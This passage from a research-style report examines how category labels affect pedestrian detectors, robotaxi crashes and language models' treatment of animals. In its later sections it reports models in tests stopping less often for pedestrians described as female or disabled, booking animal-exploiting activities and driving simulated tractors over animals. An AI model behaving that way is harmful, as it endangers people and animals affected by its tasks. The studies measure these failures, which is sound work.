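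Small boxes are the most likely main cause. Children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, which give detectors less information. Both audits of age excluded the smallest figures, but the remaining children were still smaller than the adults. A fair test would compare children and adults of equal height in the image. For example, a child 1.1 metres tall at 13 metres appears about as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 20 metres. If detectors missed both groups equally often in this test, size would be the cause. That would help engineers choose a remedy, but detectors would still miss children more often than adults at the same distance.

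Li and colleagues checked whether the small number of children distorted their result by removing adults at random. The average gap was 20.3 points with 80% of the adults left and 21.2 points with 20% left. But removing adults at random shouldn't change their miss rate much in any case. The check shows that the imbalance in the test data didn't create the gap, but because the researchers didn't retrain any detectors, it can't show whether detectors would find more children if they had trained on more of them.

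One way to test whether missing labels cause the gap would be to train the same detector twice on the same images, once with the original labels and once with labels added for the children annotators had overlooked. None of these audits did this. Based on the arithmetic of a training step, the added labels would probably have a modest effect on the measured gap, because a detector's confidence in a group falls below 0.5 only if annotators skipped more than half of it. Annotators are unlikely to have skipped more than half of the clearly visible, fairly large children the audits counted, though they could easily have skipped more than half of the distant or half-hidden children the audits left out.

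Incomplete labels did help to hide the gap. None of the datasets in the 2023 audit had the age labels it needed, so its annotators had to add them by hand before the audit could show that detectors missed children more often.

### Whom the audits leave out

Audits have label schemas too, and these are coarse. They sort people into male or female, child or adult, and lighter or darker skin. A toddler and a twelve-year-old both count as children. Someone aged 85 counts as an adult, so none of these audits could have found a gap for old people. Brandão acknowledges that annotators can't observe gender and that using two categories may be harmful.

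None of the detector audits has a label for disability. Li and colleagues explain that disability is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. That is true of many disabilities, but less so of wheelchair use. Annotators who labelled people in driving datasets for Fernández Llorca and colleagues agreed much more on means of transport, which included wheelchairs, than on age.

The audits also leave out people who appear small in the image. The 2023 audit required a height of at least 50 pixels, and the pose audit required more than 60. Smaller figures are often people whom a car still has time to avoid. A car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian from 50 metres away to have enough time to brake. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a street dataset that includes thermal images, calculates that a child about one metre tall would appear 16.5 pixels tall at that distance on one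 of its thermal sensors and 23.3 pixels tall on the other.

Height in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so this child would reach 50 pixels only at about 16 metres with the first sensor and 23 metres with the second. At 50 km/h, a car covers either distance in less than two seconds. Ordinary cameras usually have more pixels, so the child would reach 50 pixels at a greater distance, but children farther away than that would still fall below the cut-off. More than 35% of the annotated people in the dataset, and in another thermal dataset that the paper examined, were no taller than 29 pixels. An audit with a 50-pixel minimum would leave all of them out.

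Finally, if detectors and annotators tend to overlook the same children, the real gap is larger than the audits report.

### People with mobility aids

Labels are most likely to matter for wheelchair users, since nuScenes makes their category void and other datasets have no class for them. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* cites a 36% higher death rate in car accidents for wheelchair users than for standing pedestrians. But none of these audits measures how often a standard driving detector misses wheelchair users.

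The closest evidence comes from detectors trained specifically on people with mobility aids. For *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) collected 2,000 public-domain images from the internet and drew 5,932 boxes in four classes. They trained five detectors on most of the images and tested them on 196 others. The scores below are averages over the five detectors, with average precision (AP) calculated at overlaps from 50% to 95%.

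| Class | Boxes in the dataset | Average AP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a visible disability | 942 | 64.2 |
| Children without a disability | 1,646 | 52.6 |
| Other pedestrians, called "non-vulnerable" | 2,529 | 41.9 |
| Elderly people without a disability | 815 | 41.4 |

The disability class scored highest with every detector, although it had far fewer boxes than the children or the other pedestrians. The researchers suggest that the regular shapes of wheelchairs and walking canes help. But the detectors often confused elderly people with other pedestrians, which lowers the scores of both classes even when the detector finds the person. The boundary between those two classes was subjective, because the first author decided who looked 50 or older.

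In this dataset, the researchers also left people in the background unboxed when they were too small to classify, to avoid misleading the detectors with wrong labels. Unless the training code masks these people, they are treated as background during training. A single general "person" class would have avoided this error.

Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on PMMA, their outdoor dataset from Montreal. At 50% overlap, YOLOX, one of the best, had the following AP:

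- 97.6 for a person whom someone else is pushing in a wheelchair
- 88.9 for a person alone in a wheelchair
- 66.2 for a pedestrian without a mobility aid
- 46.9 for a person walking with a walker
- 16.2 for a person with a cane

A cane is thin and hard to see, so the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians. This confusion is harmless for a car that only has to stop, but it matters more for a traffic light that should give slower walkers extra time.

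Both studies suggest that detectors can find wheelchair users well if they have labels to learn from. If a driving detector did miss wheelchair users, its labels and training data would therefore be a more plausible cause than any inherent difficulty in detecting wheelchairs. Children are a different case, because detectors still often miss them even though they do have training labels.

The evidence for this is thin, however. If the boxes in the 2022 dataset are evenly spread, its test images contain only about 90 people with a visible disability, and that class combines wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches and canes. The Montreal team recorded all its videos on one day in one car park, using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. Volunteers swapped the aids, and some of the training and test images come from the same video. The camera was on a pole four metres high, well above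 the usual height of a car's camera. High scores under these conditions don't show that a detector would find an unfamiliar wheelchair on a busy street.

Neither study compared a detector trained with labels for wheelchair users with one trained on the same images without those labels. That comparison would show directly how much a missing label worsens the detection of wheelchair users.

### Driving models that read a description

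Some researchers now use general-purpose language models, including ones that accept images, to make driving decisions. These models don't depend on a fixed list of road users, but they can treat people differently when the input reveals which group those people belong to. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would stop for a pedestrian. An earlier American study found that human drivers' behaviour made Black pedestrians wait 32% longer than White ones.

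For the text version of the test, the researchers chose street images with a single pedestrian about to cross. A model described each scene, and the researchers removed any mention of gender, which produced 3,157 scenarios. They then added one personal characteristic at a time, such as "blind" or "female", and changed nothing else, so any difference in how often a tested model stopped must come from the added words.

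Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenarios that didn't mention the pedestrian's gender, but in only 61% of those that described the pedestrian as female. It stopped in about 10% of scenarios with a pedestrian described as paralysed. The model may have inferred that a paralysed person wouldn't step into the road, although every scenario described someone trying to cross. That inference can't explain why it also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. Llama-3.1 was far more consistent, stopping for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of pedestrians in each of the other disability groups. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with only small differences between groups.

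The image version is weaker evidence. Photographs can't differ only in the pedestrian, so the researchers relied on each model's own predictions about the person. They kept images in which the model classified the pedestrian as intending to cross and the car as needing to stop, then asked it separately whether the car should stop. The two answers conflicted most of the time, with typical stopping rates ranging from 30% for Qwen-3-VL to 1% for LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as having the fairest skin and 0% of those it classified as having the darkest, but a model this unreliable is unfit to drive regardless of that gap.

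All the models except GPT-4o were small enough to run inside a car, and all are weak by the standards of late 2026. They answered questions about single scenes and didn't control a vehicle. Yoldas and colleagues found that, on average, models chose to stop more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's group. Qwen-3, for example, chose to stop more often for "the pedestrian" than for someone with a more precise label. They suggest removing group information before a model decides.

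## How does a category change what a vehicle does about someone it has detected?

Removing group information, as Yoldas and colleagues suggest, has a drawback, because a car can also use a category to protect someone. In *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, Korosec (2015) reported that Google was teaching its prototypes to recognise children, even in unfamiliar outfits, and to drive more cautiously near them.

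After detecting someone, a car still has to predict where they will go, decide how much room to leave and choose how hard to brake. The category it assigns to the person can affect all three. If that category is wrong or keeps changing, the car can track a person for several seconds and still hit them.

### From a category to a manoeuvre

Suppose a car's software expects an adult at the kerb to walk at 1.4 metres per second and a child to run at 3. Over the next two seconds, it has to allow for 2.8 metres of movement by the adult and 6 metres by the child. If it classifies the child as an adult, it leaves less than half the margin it otherwise would.

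Companies rarely publish the rules that link an object's category to a vehicle's response. One of the fullest public descriptions is the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on the test cars Uber ran in Arizona in 2018. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its class and used that goal, along with the object's earlier positions, to predict its path. If that path crossed the car's, the car changed its plan.

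| Class | Goal | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane | Travel along the lane | Along the lane |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | Possibly across the road, if the software kept classifying them as a pedestrian |
| Other | None | Stationary |

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could predict a moving object's path as if the object were stationary.

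The category can also affect how a car responds to a collision. Software from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, distinguished motor vehicles and other large objects from vulnerable road users (people who are not inside vehicles). According to a technical analysis Cruise (2024) released, the object's type was one of several factors that determined how severe the software rated a collision and how the car then stopped.

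### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. The table is based on the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

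| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
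| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected the woman almost continuously, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it lost her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. When it kept one class long enough to build a new history, it assumed she was travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would.

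The prediction made 1.5 seconds before impact, that she was stationary, was especially harmful. The software planned to steer to her right, but she was walking from left to right, towards that space. The plan was no longer possible within 0.3 seconds.

Better predictions could have prevented the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point where it hit her. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase the braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

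According to the NTSB, the software failed to classify her because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, a situation its design didn't account for. But Uber trained its human operators for that situation with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

The software's ontology included a class for pedestrians, but the software had no goal for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The NTSB's explanation doesn't involve the training labels, so the crash is evidence about how a system uses categories, not about how annotators apply them.

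Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash. But that version included other updates, so the simulation can't show how much each change helped.

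### What else caused the crash

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or make the crash less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

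Uber's braking rules were a separate problem. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a full second to prevent sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. Even after that second, it was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

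The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, and its braking had built up as fast as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. This estimate ignores delays in the brakes. The braking rules therefore probably made the crash worse, but earlier prediction errors had already made it hard to avoid.

### Robotaxis and children

In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about children. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes their acknowledgment of a "lack of a high-precision Small VRU classifier" (VRU means vulnerable road user). Such a classifier would detect child-sized people so the car could adjust its driving. According to the documents, Cruise also had "low exposure to small VRUs", so it had few events from which to estimate the risk.

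Cruise's staff ran simulations with a small child near the car and could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit the child, according to a passage quoted by Newsio (2023). In a test drive described by The Daily Beast, a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it with a mirror at 28 mph. The dummy test suggests that a better classifier would not have been enough to prevent the collision, though it is unclear why the car left too little room.

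Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and had hit none on the road. It estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child per 300 million miles, and said it had since improved on that. The absence of collisions could hardly confirm such a low rate, because a fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher.

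On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its system had detected the child immediately, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Carscoops reports an impact speed of 6 mph and Waymo's claim that its system reacted faster than a human would have.

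The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. The notice that opened the investigation, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), doesn't mention how the software classified the child, so it is unknown whether the category made any difference. A car can slow down because children are likely to be nearby, even though no classifier can recognise a child who is still hidden behind an SUV.

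In the US, for example, drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its lights flashing, even if they can't see any children. NHTSA is examining whether a software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing such buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, although Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The query leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and then planned badly.

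### Cats and dogs

In May 2023, a Waymo car with a safety driver killed a small dog in San Francisco. Waymo said the dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and that the system correctly identified it but could not avoid hitting it. If that is right, a missing category did not cause the death.

In October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in the same city killed KitKat, a cat well known in its neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away after stopping for passengers. That points to a problem with seeing under the car, but it doesn't establish whether the software had detected the cat beforehand or how it had classified the cat.

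### Avoiding anything solid

A general rule to avoid anything solid makes a car less dependent on categories. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the rule's value and its limits. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

A few seconds earlier, the robotaxi had correctly classified the woman while she was crossing its lane. It still accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was there, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

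After the Nissan hit her, the software classified her only intermittently. It still braked, because it detected "occupied space" ahead and presumed this might be a vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this as something that went right. But the braking command came only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her.

Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote the technical analysis for Cruise, concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman argues that the car had enough time to stop. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her, which supports Koopman's view. A computer might have reacted within those two seconds, although a human driver probably would not have.

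Exponent ruled out the unstable classification as a factor in the dragging, because Cruise's software treated unclassified objects the same way as pedestrians after a collision. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly inferred that she had hit the side of the car. The car therefore tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. A mislabelled lane edge in its map also contributed, by making the software treat the car's position as an unacceptable place to stop.

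Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. A car that can't locate a body close to its bumper or under its floor can't avoid it, whatever rule it follows.

The rule also depends on how readily the car brakes. NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise vehicles, without judging whether each was appropriate, and found that the vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise later issued a recall over unexpected braking. Engineers therefore have a safety reason to make a car ignore weak or doubtful signals, but a small animal or a partly hidden child may produce such a signal.

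Finally, a vehicle that avoids only what is already in its way may react too late to something that moves. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second reaches the middle of a two-metre-wide path 0.7 seconds after stepping into it. In that time, a car at 45 mph travels 14 metres, a third of the distance that Uber's software needed to stop the car.

A car can do better by predicting an unknown object's path from its measured speed and direction. After the Tempe crash, Uber moved towards this by keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Predicting from motion helps with anyone already moving, but a child standing at the kerb or a dog sniffing a lamp post has no speed to project forward. To prepare for the child or dog to dash out suddenly, the car needs some idea of what kind of being it is.

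### What crash reports record

Federal crash reports sort victims into categories too. In July 2026, a car knocked down a cyclist in Miami Beach, and the bicycle struck a stationary Waymo robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report to NHTSA, which lists the cyclist as "non-motorist: cyclist". Waymo doesn't say there how its software had classified the cyclist. Even from a complete collection of such reports, one couldn't tell how often a wrong category contributed to a crash.

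In an information request to Cruise, NHTSA defined a vulnerable road user as a person, and explicitly included people in wheelchairs and on scooters. That definition is broader than the one in Waymo's (2024) study of injury risk, which covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But totals based on a broad definition can hide particular groups, just as a detector's score can when classes are merged. NHTSA's summary of its Cruise investigation includes five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury, but does not include anyone's age or whether they used a wheelchair.

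The definition doesn't cover animals. NHTSA's crash data do have an "animal" category, so a company can record hitting a dog. But Waymo had to report the Miami Beach crash because a person went to hospital, and a cat's death doesn't meet that condition. These reports therefore probably undercount the animals that vehicles hit.

Near misses are even harder to count. 404 Media described a video of a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. It found that the public had no easy way to report such events to NHTSA. When the agency opened its Cruise investigation, it acknowledged that it didn't know how many relevant pedestrian incidents had occurred in total.

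## Who can be harmed, according to the labels that train language models?

Before a company can train a language model to avoid harm, someone has to define harm in writing. Raters then apply that definition when they compare the model's answers. Only some of these definitions mention animals. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text before anyone applies a safety label, and much of how it treats animals seems to come from that text.

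### What the definitions cover

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of hired raters. The raters' instructions defined harm as harm to people, damage to property or the environment, and damage to institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. Under that definition, a rater could mark down advice that would poison a river, but the bait for the loose dog in the earlier example would count as harmful only if the rater considered the dog somebody's property.

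Some later harm taxonomies mention animals. BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset of questions and answers for safety training, has animal abuse as one of its 14 categories. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that screens chatbot conversations, classes unlawful violence towards animals as a violent crime. Both probably cover a question about how to hurt a cat, but neither clearly covers legal practices that harm animals, so a rater could label advice on packing more chickens into a shed as safe.

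OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long guides to how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's guide the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent "serious harm to users or others", and another is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. "Others" could include animals, but the goals serve a mission to benefit "all of humanity", so most raters would probably take it to mean other people.

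Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more explicit about animals. It includes harms to "non-human beings" among those Claude should weigh. It also lists the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among values that may conflict, along with people's autonomy, the protection of vulnerable groups and the benefits of innovation. The values are in no particular order, so the list doesn't settle how much an animal's pain should count against a user's wishes. One factor in weighing a harm is "how many people are affected". Read literally, this factor excludes animals, so the number of hens killed in a barn fire wouldn't count.

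The constitution also serves as labelling instructions. Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The constitution's definition of harm can therefore affect which of two answers Claude learns to give.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions "non-human welfare" too, but only among examples for companies to draw on when identifying systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. A company can consider animals and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them. The code does not allow that conclusion for four other risks, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists as loss of human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

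Companies that sign the code also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These incidents cover deaths, serious harm to people's health, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, major disruptions, and security breaches. A company that learned its model had helped someone poison a colony of stray cats would have no obvious category to report this under.

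| | People | Protected groups | Animals | Property | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT instructions | Yes | No list | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Goals of the Model Spec | "Users or others" | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Claude's Constitution | Yes | "Vulnerable groups" | Yes | As financial harm | As part of "the world" |
| EU code, risks to consider | Yes | As non-discrimination | Yes | As infrastructure | Yes |
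| EU code, incidents to report | Yes | As fundamental rights | Not named | Yes | Yes |

In explaining its constitution, Anthropic says it prefers broad principles to specific rules because a model can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test. The same trade-off applies when a list of rules omits an animal. A general principle about harm can still cover the animal, but outsiders then have a harder time checking whether the model protects it.

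### How a list decides who can be a target of hate

Definitions of hate speech usually depend on a list of groups. For example, an earlier version of the Model Spec has a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups, and anyone applying it needs to know which groups are protected.

*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) lists the attributes that AI fairness work typically protects: disability, age, gender, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, social class, appearance, sexual orientation and political views. Suppose a company gives its raters this list and shows them two posts, one arguing that disabled people shouldn't be allowed to have children and the other arguing the same about Dalits, whom the South Asian caste system ranks lowest. The raters can label the first post as hate speech straight away because disability is on the list. Caste isn't,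 so each rater has to decide whether it counts as social class, religion or ethnicity, or isn't covered.

If 40% of the raters find a label that fits posts about caste, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to give those posts a probability of about 0.4. A filter that removes anything above 0.5 would then delete the post about disabled people and keep the post about Dalits. Adding "caste" to the list would take very little work, although raters who have never heard of Dalits would also need examples.

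Dalits would still have some protection if caste were left off a schema's list of protected characteristics, because a rule against threats or harassment can cover an attack on a particular Dalit family. The omission matters most for contempt towards Dalits as a group, because there is no individual victim to trigger another rule.

### How models judge the use of animals

Species isn't on the list of protected attributes either. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are speciesist, meaning that they discriminate between beings because of their species. The researchers asked 17 models whether each of 1,003 first-person statements was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. One example was a remark about how durable the speaker's new buffalo-hide boots are. A language model wrote the statements, and three people checked them.

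On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified statements about fur as wrong most often (49%), followed by hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%). As Jotautaitė and colleagues observe, this order broadly follows Western norms, by which fur is controversial and meat is normal. More capable models didn't consistently label more statements as wrong. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet did so for 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

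The 86% is hard to interpret because all the statements are speciesist by the researchers' definition, so a model that labeled every one speciesist would score 100%. The 34% doesn't show indifference to animals, because many people who wear leather would call the remark about the boots acceptable and still object to someone beating a cow.

A smaller test shows more clearly which animals the models protect. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. When the animal was a cat, a dog or a dolphin, the models refused or objected 95% of the time. When it was a pig, a cow or a chicken, they approved or raised no objection 59% of the time. They justified violence in 19.4% of the answers about farmed animals and 0.6% of the other answers. A model that had learned nothing about harm to animals would have no reason to treat dogs and pigs differently,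 so these models had evidently learned a distinction that many people make between them.

The researchers also gave seven models psychological tests that other studies had used with people in the United States.

| Test | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speciesism scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most speciesist | About 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Save one human, or up to 100 dogs or pigs | Adults favour the human, and children do so less | Nearly always the human |
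| Save a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities | The human | No preference |
| Save a human or a chimpanzee with greater mental abilities | The human | Five of seven favour the chimpanzee |
| Save one of two humans with different mental abilities | Weak preference for the more able | Nearly all strongly favour the more able |

The models were less speciesist than people on some of these measures and more speciesist on others. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental ability rather than species, which would explain both the chimpanzee results and the preference for humans over dogs.

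The last result, which is about people, is troubling because a model that saves the more mentally able of two dying patients is discriminating by disability. Disability is on the usual list of protected attributes, so being on the list doesn't guarantee protection. The models may have relied on mental ability partly because the dilemmas emphasised it, and the researchers can't tell whether the models would have relied just as much on an irrelevant detail given the same emphasis. The tests are also probably in the models' training data.

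### How models treat animals when they act

Most early tests of this kind scored only what models wrote. In 2025, for example, Kaņepājs and colleagues released the Animal Harm Benchmark, in which an AI judge scores models' answers to questions about animals. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead give models tools and record what the models do to animals.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book activities for tourists. Each of the 13 scenarios offered six to eight activities, at least one of which exploited animals. The user never mentioned animal welfare, and the harmful activity matched the request best. For example, a user who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville could get a bullfight, a flamenco show or a tour of the cathedral roof. The researchers also varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and ran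 each version three times, for 156 bookings per model.

Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful activities 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models scored between 19% and 40%. When the researchers changed the instructions so that the model worked for a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affect, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%.

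Random choice is a harsh baseline, since no sensible travel agent books at random. An agent that only tried to match the request would have booked the harmful activity nearly every time and scored close to 0%, whereas even the worst models sometimes avoided it. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models disregarded animals or were attending to the user's request, and they plan to find out what human travel agents would book.

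In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or steer around it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel. Each tractor starts with about 200 units, more than enough to bring in the harvest without hitting anything. Rocks and hay bales also get in the way. Hitting a rock damages the tractor, and nearly every model avoided nearly every rock, so misunderstanding the controls doesn't explain the animals' deaths.

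Under one version of the instructions, the crew will be scored partly on its morality, with no definition of the word and no mention of how to treat animals. With these instructions, the share of animals each model met and drove over was 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Five of the six reasoning models in the main comparison stayed under 6%. Terra also brought in the most corn, so sparing animals didn't have to mean losing much of the harvest.

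When the researchers removed the references to morality, all six models drove over more than 84% of the animals and at least 99% of the hay bales, so they treated animals only slightly better than hay. The moral instruction was also easy to weaken. When the researchers added four lines about how the tractor works, the share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length did not have this effect.

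In the game, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Farmed animals had fared worse in the writing test by Jotautaitė and colleagues. The game's pigs and chickens belong to a family farm, so the models may have been protecting property. Concern for property would be a poor substitute for concern about pain, because it doesn't protect wild animals such as opossums.

The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Of four models tested on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the travel test and lowest on the farm test. The travel test measures whether a model detects a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the farm test measures whether it will give something up to avoid a harm it has been shown. A company that used only one of the benchmarks could easily choose the wrong model for the other kind of task.

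### Are the labels responsible?

Companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to trace a model's behaviour, such as how it handles a booking or a dead opossum, back to a safety label. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that ordinary training text and safety training that favours human interests both contribute, but say they can't identify the causes. Researchers can get better evidence from smaller models, which they can train themselves.

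*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that concern for animals can exist without safety labels. It tests two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. For each of 50 questions, the researchers wrote one answer that favoured animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers were almost the same length and used nearly the same words about animals. Both models gave the pro-animal answer a higher probability on 48 of the 50 questions.

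To measure the strength of this preference, the researchers averaged the log probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the pro-animal answer and subtracted the same average for the other answer. The difference was 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Since e^0.774 is about 2.2 and e^0.594 is about 1.8, the typical token in the pro-animal answer was roughly twice as probable as the typical token in the other answer.

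So a model can favour animals in text before any rater has labelled anything. But the other answers had to concede a point and then argue against it, and they may have been less probable simply because they read less smoothly. Comparing these answers with similar pairs about an unrelated topic would help rule this out.

The travel benchmark also suggests that ordinary text affects models' choices. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time, although both keep marine mammals in captivity. A harm category such as "animal abuse" would hardly distinguish them. Brazilek and colleagues used data from web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate what share of the public discussion of each activity is about animal welfare. Models tended to avoid activities with a higher share (rank correlation 0.58, where 1 is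 a perfect match). The total amount of welfare discussion predicted their choices less well. With only 13 activities, this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if models learn the balance of opinion in their training text.

Safety labels can still change what a model does with these attitudes. If the labels omit a kind of harm, the outcome is left to chance only when the kinder answer is just as useful to the person asking. Suppose raters compare recommending a bullfight with recommending a flamenco show to the tourist in Seville. If their instructions don't mention animals, perhaps 90% prefer the bullfight because it fits the request better. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it scores the bullfight ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points above the flamenco show. If raters must count harm to animals and only 30% still prefer the bullfight, the difference that minimizes the loss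 is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the flamenco show scores higher.

Raters who ignore the bull therefore train the model to book the bullfight, even though none of them wants to hurt the bull. The theorem on omitted interests describes the same pressure, which may partly explain why models that favour animals in writing often don't when they have a task to finish.

Training on text about animals can also strengthen or weaken a model's preference for pro-animal answers, depending on how the text is written. Brazilek and Dunn trained the two base models further on sets of 100 short passages, changing one feature of the writing at a time. For example, one passage described a moral duty to free an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, while its counterpart described a protocol for avoiding obstruction and contamination. Moral language strengthened the preference compared with neutral language, by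 0.174 for Llama and 0.073 for Mistral. Hedged language weakened it compared with definite statements, by 0.142 for Llama and 0.095 for Mistral. Most of the sets left Llama with a weaker preference than it had before this training, even though every passage was about animals.

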